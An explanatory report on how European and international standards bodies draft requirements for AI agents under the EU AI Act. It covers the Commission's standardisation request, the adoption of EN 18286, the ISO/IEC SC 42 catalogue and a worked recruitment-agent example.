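# Whether technical standards bodies can write meaningful requirements for AI agents

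## What is a technical standard, and when is a requirement in it meaningful?

A technical standard is a document that gives agreed rules, guidelines or characteristics for a product or an activity, for many people to use repeatedly. Standards set the size of A4 paper and the shape of plugs, for example. Private organisations write most standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work worldwide, and CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. The definition in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2021), the drafting rules for ISO and IEC committees, also requires that the participants have reached consensus and that a recognised body has approved the text. A standard is not binding by itself, but becomes binding when, for instance, a law or a contract refers to it.

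The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, states in general terms what high-risk AI systems must achieve and relies on standards for the technical detail. High-risk systems are those that fall under the Act's strictest product rules because of their use, such as screening job applicants, or their role in a regulated product. CEN and CENELEC write the standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. An international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, writes AI standards for use anywhere. AI agents, which plan and act over many steps with little human involvement, are a hard case for all these bodies. Whether they can write meaningful requirements for agents depends first on what a requirement is.

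### Requirements, recommendations and explanations

In a standard, a sentence's verb determines how binding it is. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Other passages are informative, meaning they explain but impose no obligations.

In an imaginary standard for kitchen tables, "The table shall bear 100 kilograms at its centre for one hour without cracking" is a requirement, so a maker whose table cracks cannot claim to meet the standard. "The table should have rounded corners" is a recommendation, so a table with sharp corners still conforms. A note explaining that the 100 kilograms allow for an adult sitting on the table is informative text.

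Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German body concerned with standards and safety at work, warn that judges could expect a company to have known and followed even the non-binding content of a standard. They advise committees to decide clearly whether they need a requirement and, if not, to consider leaving the matter out.

ISO/IEC define a requirement as an expression of "objectively verifiable criteria" that anyone claiming conformance must meet without deviation. Their committees may include only verifiable requirements. The rules ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective. Committees also may not specify a product's reliability or lifetime unless they know of a test that can verify the claim in a reasonably short time.

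### Process and outcome

The 100-kilogram rule is an outcome requirement, which means the product itself must have a property or reach a stated level of performance. A process requirement instead requires the maker to carry out and document an activity. One for the table might be "The manufacturer shall measure the moisture of each delivery of timber and keep the results for five years." An inspector can check this from the records alone, but a manufacturer with perfect records can still sell tables that collapse.

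ISO and IEC tell their committees to describe performance instead of design wherever possible, so that makers stay free to innovate. In their example, a table should meet criteria for stability and strength instead of having "four wooden legs". Tests on the final product should usually replace rules about manufacturing.

The same rules allow exceptions that matter for AI. For pressure vessels, inspecting the manufacturing process can be necessary, since a maker cannot burst every vessel to measure its strength. ISO/IEC also concede that performance testing can become complicated, long and costly. If no practical test covers what an AI agent might do, evidence about how its provider built and checked it may be the best available.

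### What EU law leaves to the standards

Under EU product law, legislators set essential requirements, which are aims, and standards bodies write specifications that a manufacturer can build to. The EU's regulation on standardisation says that legislators should define those aims precisely, so that standards bodies do not misinterpret them (European Union, 2012). Following a standard is voluntary, but it can give a product a "presumption of conformity". Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard (one written at its request to support an EU law) in the EU's Official Journal, a product that complies with the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission explains that authorities would then have to disprove conformity.

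A provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its name, may comply without following harmonised standards. The text of the Act in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 17* then requires it to document how it will comply. A document that contains only recommendations cannot give a provider a presumption of conformity, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

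Articles 9 to 15 of the Act hold the essential requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 17 adds duties for the provider's organisation. In the version of July 2026, which EdLaw's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces for the first seven, they demand roughly the following:

- Article 9, risk management: the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and reduces them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It tests the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand.
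- Article 10, data: the data for training and testing are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider looks for biases and gaps in them.
- Article 11, documentation: before sale, the provider draws up a technical file that demonstrates compliance, and then keeps it current.
- Article 12, logs: the system can record events automatically, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor its operation.
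- Article 13, transparency: the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, receives clear instructions on its purpose, limits and expected accuracy, and can interpret its output.
- Article 14, human oversight: people can effectively oversee the system while it runs. They can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too readily, override its output and bring it to a safe stop.
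- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system reaches an "appropriate level" of all three and performs consistently throughout its life. It withstands errors and faults as well as possible, and also attacks.
- Article 17, quality management: the provider has written policies and procedures for design, testing, data, monitoring after sale, incident reports and staff responsibilities.

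The amending law, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems.

Article 17 consists almost wholly of process requirements, Article 15 is mainly about outcomes, and Article 9 mixes the two. The articles use terms such as "appropriate", "acceptable", "sufficiently" and "as possible". A committee that copied these terms into a standard as its criteria would be using the kind of wording that the ISO/IEC rules exclude, such as "sufficiently strong". Legislators may use such terms, and a law that covers both exam marking and medical devices can hardly avoid them, but someone has to replace them with specific criteria.

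The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks the standards committees for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria", with the qualifier "where applicable". It also accepts specifications based on technology, process or methodology. A committee could therefore follow the request and still write a standard that specifies a process where the law requires an outcome.

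### An agent that recruits

The AI Act does not define an agent, and the European Commission calls its thinking on regulating agents "only preliminary". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) characterise agents by five functions: planning, using external tools, taking steps without approval, affecting the outside world, and adapting to feedback. In short, an AI agent is an AI system that plans, uses external tools and carries out several steps towards a goal with little human involvement in between.

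According to Nannini and colleagues, organisations already deploy agents at scale in fields including recruitment. Suppose a software company sells an agent to an employer, who then receives 400 applications for a job. The agent opens each application in the employer's applicant database, compares it with the job description, ranks the candidates and emails them interview invitations or rejections. Under the Act, the software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the agent is high-risk because it screens job applicants.

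Each of the five functions makes this agent harder to assess than a program that reads one application and returns one score. The agent plans by breaking "fill this vacancy" into smaller tasks and setting their order, so two runs on the same applications may take different routes. Its tools are the database, a calendar and an email account, so its behaviour depends on software that the provider may not control. Nannini and colleagues call tool use the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. Nobody at the employer approves each step, so a recruiter who looks only at the final ranking sees little of how the agent produced it.

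The emails matter most to the candidates, because correcting the ranking later does not undo a rejection already sent. The agent also adapts by checking the results of its actions and revising its plan. If it keeps a memory as well, for example of which candidates the recruiters liked, it may rank candidates differently in June from how it did when an assessor examined it in January. Such a change after assessment, whether from memory, new tools or learning, is called behavioural drift.

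### Four tests of a meaningful requirement

A requirement for an AI agent can follow every drafting rule and still accomplish nothing. To be meaningful, it should be determinate, valid, demanding and durable.

A requirement is determinate if competent assessors who follow its procedure reach the same verdict. This is the ISO/IEC idea of verifiability, and it is harder to achieve with AI. Bisconti and Galisai point out that standards rely on methods that give independent parties consistent results, but the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. Engineers can suppress this variation by fixing the model's random choices, the hardware and the software versions, but those conditions often differ from real use. Bisconti and Galisai would therefore redefine reproducibility to require that two laboratories obtain measurements that stay stable under controlled variation, with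 the uncertainty stated, rather than identical outputs.

Suppose a standard requires the recruitment agent to reject at most 5% of qualified applicants, and the agent's true rate is exactly 5%. Two laboratories each test it on 200 qualified applicants. The standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation, is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. One laboratory could easily measure 3.5% and pass the agent while the other measures 6.5% and fails it, without either having made a mistake. With 5,000 applicants the standard error falls to 0.3 points, and serious disagreement remains only over agents very close to the limit. To make the requirement determinate, the standard therefore has to specify not only the limit but also the sample size, how to draw the sample and how to treat borderline results.

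A test is valid if passing it indicates the property people want. Bisconti and Galisai criticize current benchmarks because they often reward surface pattern matching, and small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. The Commission addresses the same problem in its request, where it defines accuracy as the ability to perform the task the provider designed the system for, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is one metric among several. For the recruitment agent, a score for agreement with an employer's past hiring decisions would be easy to compute, but it would measure how well the agent imitates those decisions, including the bad ones.

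A requirement is demanding only if some plausible system would fail it; otherwise it has no effect. A rule that every current product meets can still be demanding, because it can keep a worse one off the market. Demanding requirements are particularly hard to write into general AI standards because tolerable error differs so much between uses. Bisconti and Galisai observe that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They conclude that general standards cannot set performance thresholds for every sector, and propose setting them in separate sector profiles. Without such profiles, the provider tends to choose the threshold and may choose one that its product already meets. The Joint Research Centre wants standards to counter this by requiring evidence that the chosen metrics and thresholds are appropriate.

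Finally, a requirement is durable if it still fits the next generation of systems. ISO and IEC ask committees to leave room for future technology, but in 2024 the Joint Research Centre found that existing international standards did not address many modern AI systems, such as those based on generative AI.

A requirement can pass one of these tests and fail another. The four below are invented, and all concern the recruitment agent.

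| Requirement | Determinate | Valid | Demanding | Durable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent shall rank candidates with appropriate accuracy. | No | Names the right property but gives no way to measure it | No, any provider can argue that it passes | Yes |
| The provider shall keep a written plan for testing accuracy. | Yes, if the standard lists the contents | Weakly, since a poor agent can have a good plan | Hardly | Yes |
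| The agent shall reject at most 5% of a published set of 5,000 qualified applicants. | Yes, with a rule for borderline results | Only if the set resembles the employer's applicants | Yes, at first | No, later models may have trained on the set |
| The agent shall send no rejection until a recruiter has approved it. | Yes | Partly, since a recruiter may approve without reading | Yes, a fully automatic agent fails | Yes, while rejection remains a separate step |

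The second and third rows show a tradeoff that is hard to remove by redrafting. A process requirement such as the written plan is easy to check and stays useful over time, but it provides little information about the agent. A fixed outcome test provides more, but becomes less useful as developers train on the material or tune their systems to it. A committee could keep the 5% limit and have an independent laboratory collect fresh applications for every assessment. That would improve validity and durability, but it would cost more, and the laboratories would have to show that their different samples were equally hard.

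## How is a standard for the AI Act drafted, and how does it gain legal effect?

Under the AI Act, a committee's choice between a written testing plan and a 5% limit has no legal effect until several other bodies have acted. The European Commission requests a standard, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC drafts it, national standards bodies vote on it, and the Commission decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. By December 2026 only one standard had completed this path: EN 18286, on the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. It failed a vote on the way. (The prefix "EN" marks an adopted European standard and "prEN" a draft.)

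### The Commission's request

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. It issued a new one, C(2025) 3871, on 23 June 2025, partly to match the final law and partly because CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays". Standards bodies call the two requests M/593 and M/613. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes M/613 as an amendment, but the Commission's decision formally repeals the first request and replaces it.

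Before requesting a standard, the Commission consults the standards bodies and the EU-funded organisations that represent groups such as consumers and workers, and it obtains the opinion of a committee of member states. CEN and CENELEC can then refuse the request. They accepted the 2023 request and have worked under its successor.

The 2025 request covers ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the law. It set a deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after the Commission adopted it, and CEN and CENELEC had not finished any of the standards by then. The request expires on 28 February 2027. Most of the standards are unlikely to be ready by then, so the Commission will probably have to extend the request or replace it again.

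Much of the request concerns the link between a standard and the law. Each harmonised standard must contain an "Annex Z", which matches its clauses to the legal requirements they cover and lists any relevant requirements the standard leaves out. A clause that only refers to another standard does not count as covering any requirement. If a definition differs from the one in the Act, the Act's definition prevails. These rules let providers see how far the presumption of conformity extends. The Commission also wants the standards to address systems that keep learning after sale, but the request does not mention agents.

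### Drafting and early review

According to CEN-CENELEC, the drafting committee, JTC 21, dates from June 2021, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. Experts join through their national standards body. Working Group 2 drafts the texts on risk, quality management and conformity assessment. Working Group 3 covers data and bias, Working Group 4 covers logging, transparency, oversight, accuracy and robustness, and Working Group 5 covers cybersecurity.

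A draft goes through several rounds of comments inside its working group. Experts send comments, the draft's editor proposes an answer to each, and anyone who disagrees can ask the group to reconsider. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's Task Group Inclusiveness, describes such rounds for several drafts in the winter of 2025–26. Since the groups work by consensus, a lasting disagreement can hold up a draft long before any country votes on it.

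The European Commission follows the drafting closely but does not write any of the standards, as it explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It has registered seven officials as observers in JTC 21. They have no vote, but they attend meetings, explain the law and point out problems that could later prevent citation. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards together and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

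The officials used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible, which is close to the idea of a determinate requirement. The standard's requirements should also apply to a product's design and properties, not to a company's competence or resources. That criterion suits the outcomes in Article 15 but fits the process requirements in Article 17 poorly.

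By early 2026 the working groups were sending finished drafts to the Commission before the public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. They sent the draft on risk management in December 2025. The Commission's formal position is that it may not interfere with the technical content if the procedure was correct and the text matches the law. But a committee that ignores the Commission's comments risks having it refuse the standard at the end.

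### How EN 18286 passed

For quality management, the Commission first considered whether it could use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations manage AI that ISO and IEC published in 2023. It concluded that the standard was unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore had to write a European standard.

The public enquiry on that draft opened on 30 October 2025 and closed at the end of January 2026. To pass, a draft needs the support of enough national members, and those members must represent enough of the population. A few populous countries can therefore block a draft that most members support, and many small countries can block one that the biggest members want. The draft met neither threshold, and the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness counted 1,288 comments.

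In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft that passed its enquiry could be published without a second, formal vote, according to the November 2025 edition of the Task Group's newsletter. EN 18286 could not use this rule because its enquiry vote had failed. Its editor proposed a resolution for every comment, and the working group planned to meet in London from 2 to 6 March 2026 to discuss the resolutions that experts still disputed.

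CEN and CENELEC approved the revised text in June, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), or on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The dates may refer to different steps, such as the end of the vote and the formal adoption. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) still listed the standard as unpublished on 21 July in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a webinar for the British certification company BSI. CEN and CENELEC announced its publication on 30 July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*.

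The Commission still had to assess the final text and cite it. It has often paid outside consultants to assess standards in other fields, but for the AI Act it chose to rely on its own AI Office, with support from its Joint Research Centre. It cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and according to Digital Policy Alert, the standard applied from 14 October 2026. That was eleven weeks after publication and almost a year after the enquiry opened.

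A cited standard can still lose its status. The European Parliament or a member state can object that the standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

### The requested standards in December 2026

The table below lists the main documents for the ten subjects. It draws on Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 list from Luxembourg's standards authorities; the Task Group's newsletter; and project pages from the German standards body DIN, such as *AI trustworthiness framework*. Any dates given for stages are the latest known.

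| Subject | Article | Document | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft (May 2026) |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284 on datasets, prEN 18283 on bias | Drafts (July 2026) |
| Logging | 12 | prEN ISO/IEC 24970, prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry on 24970 closed in February 2026; 18229-1 in development (July 2026) |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development; German edition of the draft due in January 2027 |
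| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development (July 2026) |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18229-4 | Project begun in August 2026 |
| Robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-5 | Project begun in August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In development (July 2026) |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | In force as a cited standard since 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development (July 2026) |

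Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to cover technical documentation in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management. JTC 21 is also writing companion documents. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, one is a technical report that explains how the standards fit together but contains no requirements and will not give a presumption of conformity.

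The part numbers of prEN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework", changed during 2026. In February, Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. By July, JTC 21 had split the old Part 1 into Part 1 on logging, Part 2 on transparency and Part 3 on human oversight. Accuracy has since become Part 4 and robustness Part 5, and DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both projects.

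Some sources still use the old titles or the old division between the parts. The German project page titles Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary that describes transparency. The BSI webinar of July 2026 used the old division, and the risk management draft of May 2026 cites Part 1 under its old title. A reader who sees "prEN 18229-2" therefore has to check which subject it refers to.

JTC 21's experts had already revised a joint text on accuracy and robustness before the August start date. In January 2026, they discussed the last requests for changes before sending the text to the Commission. Still, both subjects now seem to be among the furthest from citation, so the standards on outcomes are arriving last, while the one on the provider's processes came first.

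### What a provider gains from citation

The presumption begins on the day the reference appears in the Official Journal, as the European Commission explains in a similar decision on standards for another EU law. If the provider of the recruitment agent follows EN 18286, the presumption covers its quality management system, but not how accurately the agent ranks candidates or whether a recruiter can stop it in time. Until the Commission cites standards on those subjects, the provider must use its own methods to show that the agent complies with Articles 9 to 15.

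The presumption comes from following the standard, so a private company's certificate is not necessary either. Naderi and colleagues, however, present certification to EN 18286 as one possible route to the presumption.

The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives the late standards as one reason for the changes.

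Following a standard is separate from the conformity assessment that every high-risk system must undergo before sale. Article 43 determines who carries it out:

- For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system. No outside body takes part.
- For biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied cited standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.
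- For AI in already regulated products, the provider follows the procedure that the product law prescribes, which often involves a notified body. If that body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own.

Naderi and colleagues state that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. That is incorrect for most of Annex III. BSI sells such assessments.

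Without the missing standards, providers of biometric systems cannot choose self-assessment. The effect on the recruitment agent is less direct. Its provider judges its own product, so if the provider reads a vague requirement leniently, an authority might not find out until the agent has rejected thousands of people.

### When the Commission can write the rules itself

If the standards do not arrive or are inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications", technical rules that give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. A provider who departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, so they leave less freedom than a voluntary standard. The Commission must repeal them, at least in part, once it cites a standard on the same requirements.

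The Commission may use this power only if two conditions hold. First, the standards bodies must have refused its request, missed the deadline, or delivered standards that depart from the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a suitable standard, and none can be likely to appear there within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC missed the August 2025 deadline, so the first condition seems to hold. The second is harder to establish while JTC 21 is still producing drafts, and "reasonable period" has no fixed length.

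So far the Commission has not wanted to use the power. It told the Ombudsman, in reply to questions sent in September 2025, that it was not planning common specifications and could publish guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory. The reason it gave is that standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. Common specifications would also be difficult to write. If JTC 21 cannot agree on how to measure an agent's robustness, Commission officials would have to solve the same technical problem with fewer engineers.

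### Are the standards part of the law?

Private bodies write these standards, but they help determine whether a company has obeyed the law. The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with this combination in two important cases, neither of them about AI.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal. The Court could therefore interpret the standard even though a private organisation had written it. The case concerned a Dublin youth centre whose floors and ceilings had cracked. The builder sued the supplier of the stone fill under the building, and the Irish Supreme Court referred the question because their contract relied on an Irish standard that implemented a European one. The Court of Justice based its decision partly on the Commission's control over the standard-setting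 process, including "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

The Court also held that the presumption of conformity did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the stone was fit for sale under national contract law. By analogy, an employer could probably sue the provider of a faulty recruitment agent even if the provider had followed every cited standard.

After the judgment, the Commission tightened its procedures. It wrote guidance for officials on checking standards, revised its template for requesting them, and moved references to them from the notices part of the Official Journal to the legislation part. These changes help explain why Commission officials examined the AI drafts so early. If a cited standard is part of the law, the Commission shares responsibility for any defects in it.

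In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations challenged the Commission's refusal to give them copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission had wanted to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled for the organisations, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

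Now that EN 18286 has legal effect, the judgment should allow anyone to request it from the Commission. The judgment did not order the standards bodies to publish their texts or stop selling them, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a commercial catalogue page, still lists EN 18286 for sale as a download.

There is still a dispute over whether the same openness should apply to drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman that the public could not see the committee's minutes and working documents or find out whom its experts work for. It argued that rules with legal effect should be made transparently. The European Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the 2024 judgment does not cover it, and that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and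 CENELEC. It added that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

The Commission's reading of the judgment is plausible, because the Court's reasoning depended on legal effects that only a cited standard has. Its point about the enquiry is weaker, because the working group has made most of its choices by then. If JTC 21 dropped a numerical limit for agents before the enquiry, outsiders would see a draft without the limit and no record of who had opposed it or why. In November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked for more openness at this stage, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

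## What does the international committee SC 42 produce, and whom does it bind?

JTC 21 takes some of its documents, including the logging standard and the basic vocabulary, from SC 42, the international committee on AI. SC 42's texts bind nobody by themselves, and few contain requirements that an AI agent could fail. They still matter because auditors certify companies against one of them and European drafters reuse others.

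### Members, stages and votes

SC 42 is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and IEC for information technology. JTC 1 has 47 national bodies, more than 4,500 experts and more than 500 standards in development, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026). Its members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN, not governments or companies. Each member has one vote, so Luxembourg's counts as much as China's, whereas voting in CEN and CENELEC also takes population into account.

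Working groups draft the texts, and a plenary meeting twice a year decides what they work on. Five working groups cover foundations, data, trustworthiness, applications and computational methods, and joint groups with other committees cover subjects such as testing. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced that more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts would take part in the April 2026 plenary.

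ISO numbers the stages of a project, and the main ones are:

- Proposal (10): members vote on whether to start the project.
- Preparatory (20): a working group writes a draft.
- Committee (30): members comment on a committee draft, or CD.
- Enquiry (40): all national bodies can vote on a draft international standard, or DIS.
- Approval (50): they vote on the final draft, or FDIS. The committee can skip this stage if the DIS passed and needs no technical changes.
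- Publication (60), followed by periodic review.

A draft international standard (DIS) passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions do not count. If the only votes come from 27 participating members, 18 in favour meet the first condition, but the nine against are a third of all votes, so the draft fails.

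Starting a project is easier than agreeing on a standard. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record several disputed proposals. Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to a ballot on guidance for the quality of generative AI's output, and four more countries abstained, but the plenary sent the proposal to a twelve-week ballot. A new project number is therefore evidence that some countries want a standard, but much weaker evidence that the committee will agree on one.

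Whether a document can contain requirements depends on its type. International standards and technical specifications (TS) can contain them. Committees use a TS when a subject is still developing or lacks the support for a full standard. A technical report (TR) contains only information. The October 2024 plenary registered a report on data profiles without a ballot, over France's objection.

### What the catalogue contains for agents

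ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), better known as ISO/IEC 22989, sets out the common vocabulary. It already defines an AI agent, but in the old textbook sense of an automated thing that senses its surroundings and acts towards goals, which includes a robot vacuum cleaner. The definition does not refer to planning, external tools or unapproved steps.

The scale of automation in ISO/IEC 22989 is more useful because it lets a committee write different rules for different levels. Nannini and colleagues equate a fully autonomous agent with level 5, at which a system performs its whole mission without outside intervention. The recruitment agent would be at level 5 if it handled a vacancy from the first application to the last rejection email, and lower if it had to wait for a recruiter before each rejection. At the level above 5, a system could change its own goals or field of use without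 oversight, which Nannini and colleagues dismiss as science fiction. The standard itself attaches no duties to the levels.

SC 42 is preparing two amendments to this vocabulary. Amendment 1 adds terms for generative AI. Its European enquiry closed in November 2025, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) gives March 2027 as the publication date. The committee sells most of its standards but supported a request to make this amendment free (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). SC 42 registered Amendment 2 in October 2025, and ISO/IEC's latest listing puts it at stage 20.00, the start of drafting. Amendment 2 may update the definition of an agent, but the public project entries don't state its scope.

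ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems, is SC 42's best-known document and the one companies seek certification against. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds, all of which are process requirements. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and society, which ISO/IEC 42001 also requires.

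ISO/IEC TS 8200 applies more directly to agents. It covers controllability, meaning whether a person or another system can intervene in an automated AI system and change what it does. The ISO/IEC 42119 series, which SC 42 created in October 2024, covers testing. It began with an overview and a part on verification and validation, which are checks that a system meets its specification and suits its intended use.

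Singapore has since proposed a further part, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI through benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The proposal builds on Singapore's AI Verify toolkit and its starter kit for testing applications based on language models, according to W.Media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026). A government that already has a working method can give an international committee a head start, and in doing so it gains influence over what everyone else will count as a test.

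| Document | Type | What it contains | Could an agent fail it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Standard (2022) | Definitions and concepts | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Standard (2023) | Requirements for an organisation's management system | No, only the organisation could |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Standard (2025) | Guidance on impact assessment | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Technical specification (2024) | A framework for controllability, with some general requirements | In principle, but it sets no numerical limits |
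| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 and 42119-3 | Technical specifications | Mainly methods for testing, verification and validation | Only against criteria from elsewhere |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Proposal (April 2026) | Methods for testing generative AI | Depends on the final text |

SC 42 also has projects on human oversight (ISO/IEC 42105), the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC 24029) and logging (ISO/IEC 24970). Its sister committee on security, SC 27, deals with attacks on AI systems (ISO/IEC 27090).

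The gap in the table's last column is partly deliberate, since a general standard can hardly set one threshold for every sector. An international method for testing agents would still be valuable, but someone else would have to set the thresholds.

### New projects on agents

By the summer of 2026, SC 42 had no visible project devoted to AI agents. Its only proposal in the July list of new work from ISO (2026) concerned conformity assessment, and it had none in the August list. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) approved trend reports on uncrewed systems, brain-inspired computing and virtual cities at its November plenary, but none on agents. The highlights of its May 2026 plenary did not mention agents either. These lists would not show work inside existing projects, such as the second amendment to the vocabulary. An October 2024 proposal for a framework on "human-machine teaming" could also cover people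 who work alongside agents.

Other committees have been quicker to put the word in a title:

- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, approved F.748.93, a framework with requirements for the interoperability of AI agents, on 29 August 2026, according to ISO (2026). Interoperability concerns whether agents can work together, which is a different matter from whether they act safely.
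- ISO's committee on blockchain and similar shared ledgers, TC 307, proposed ISO 26983, a governance framework for managing "agent trustworthiness". The ballot opened in August 2026 and was due to close on 30 October.
- ITU's security group started a technical report on trust frameworks for agentic AI and informed SC 42 of it in December 2025, as ITU's *LS/o on new work item of TR.ltf-AAI* (2025) records.

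SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) says the committee is supposed to be the focus of JTC 1's work on AI and to guide other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. But SC 42 has no power over ITU and can only advise TC 307. If each body defines an agent to suit its own technology, a provider could face several incompatible definitions before SC 42 has updated its own.

The proposed ISO/IEC 26741 on conformity assessment, whose ballot ran from April to July 2026, may matter more for agents than its title suggests. It would provide a framework for describing an AI system as the object of an assessment. A description of the recruitment agent would have to specify whether the assessment covers only the language model and its instructions or also the email account, the applicant database and the memory. If the description left out the memory, the assessment would not cover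 behavioural drift caused by stored preferences.

A related proposal, ISO/IEC 26582, is about assessing an AI system's "functional correctness", roughly whether it gives the right results. ISO (2026) lists its ballot as closed on 30 April. The proposal is one of the few SC 42 projects that aim to judge a system's results instead of the organisation behind it.

### How an international text becomes European

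ISO and CEN have cooperated under the Vienna Agreement since 1991, and IEC and CENELEC have a similar arrangement. European bodies can adopt a finished international text, as they did when ISO/IEC 22989:2022 became EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023, or one side can lead the drafting and both vote on the same text in parallel. DIN's *Information technology* lists both SC 42 and JTC 21 as responsible for the second amendment to the vocabulary, which is a joint project.

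An international standard binds national standards bodies more strongly once CEN or CENELEC adopts it as a European standard. ISO's members may vote for a standard and then ignore it at home, but members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt every European standard nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Even so, an adopted international standard gives no presumption of conformity until the European Commission cites it.

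The Commission can cite standards that originated internationally. For medical devices, it has cited EN ISO 13485 on quality management and EN ISO 14971 on risk management, both ISO texts with European annexes. Its reasons for rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act therefore concern that standard's content.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act

The Commission objected that ISO's management standards and the AI Act differ in their concept of risk and their overall objective. The ISO standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO 14971, the medical device standard, uses nearly the same definition as the Act.

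Suppose the recruitment agent wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants, and almost none of them finds out. The harm to these applicants is the same whether or not they discover the cause, but the risk to the provider may be small, since few will complain and the employer still fills its vacancies. An organisation that ranks risks by their effect on its own objectives could reasonably rank this one near the bottom. Article 9 still requires it to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, regardless of how much the risk affects its business.

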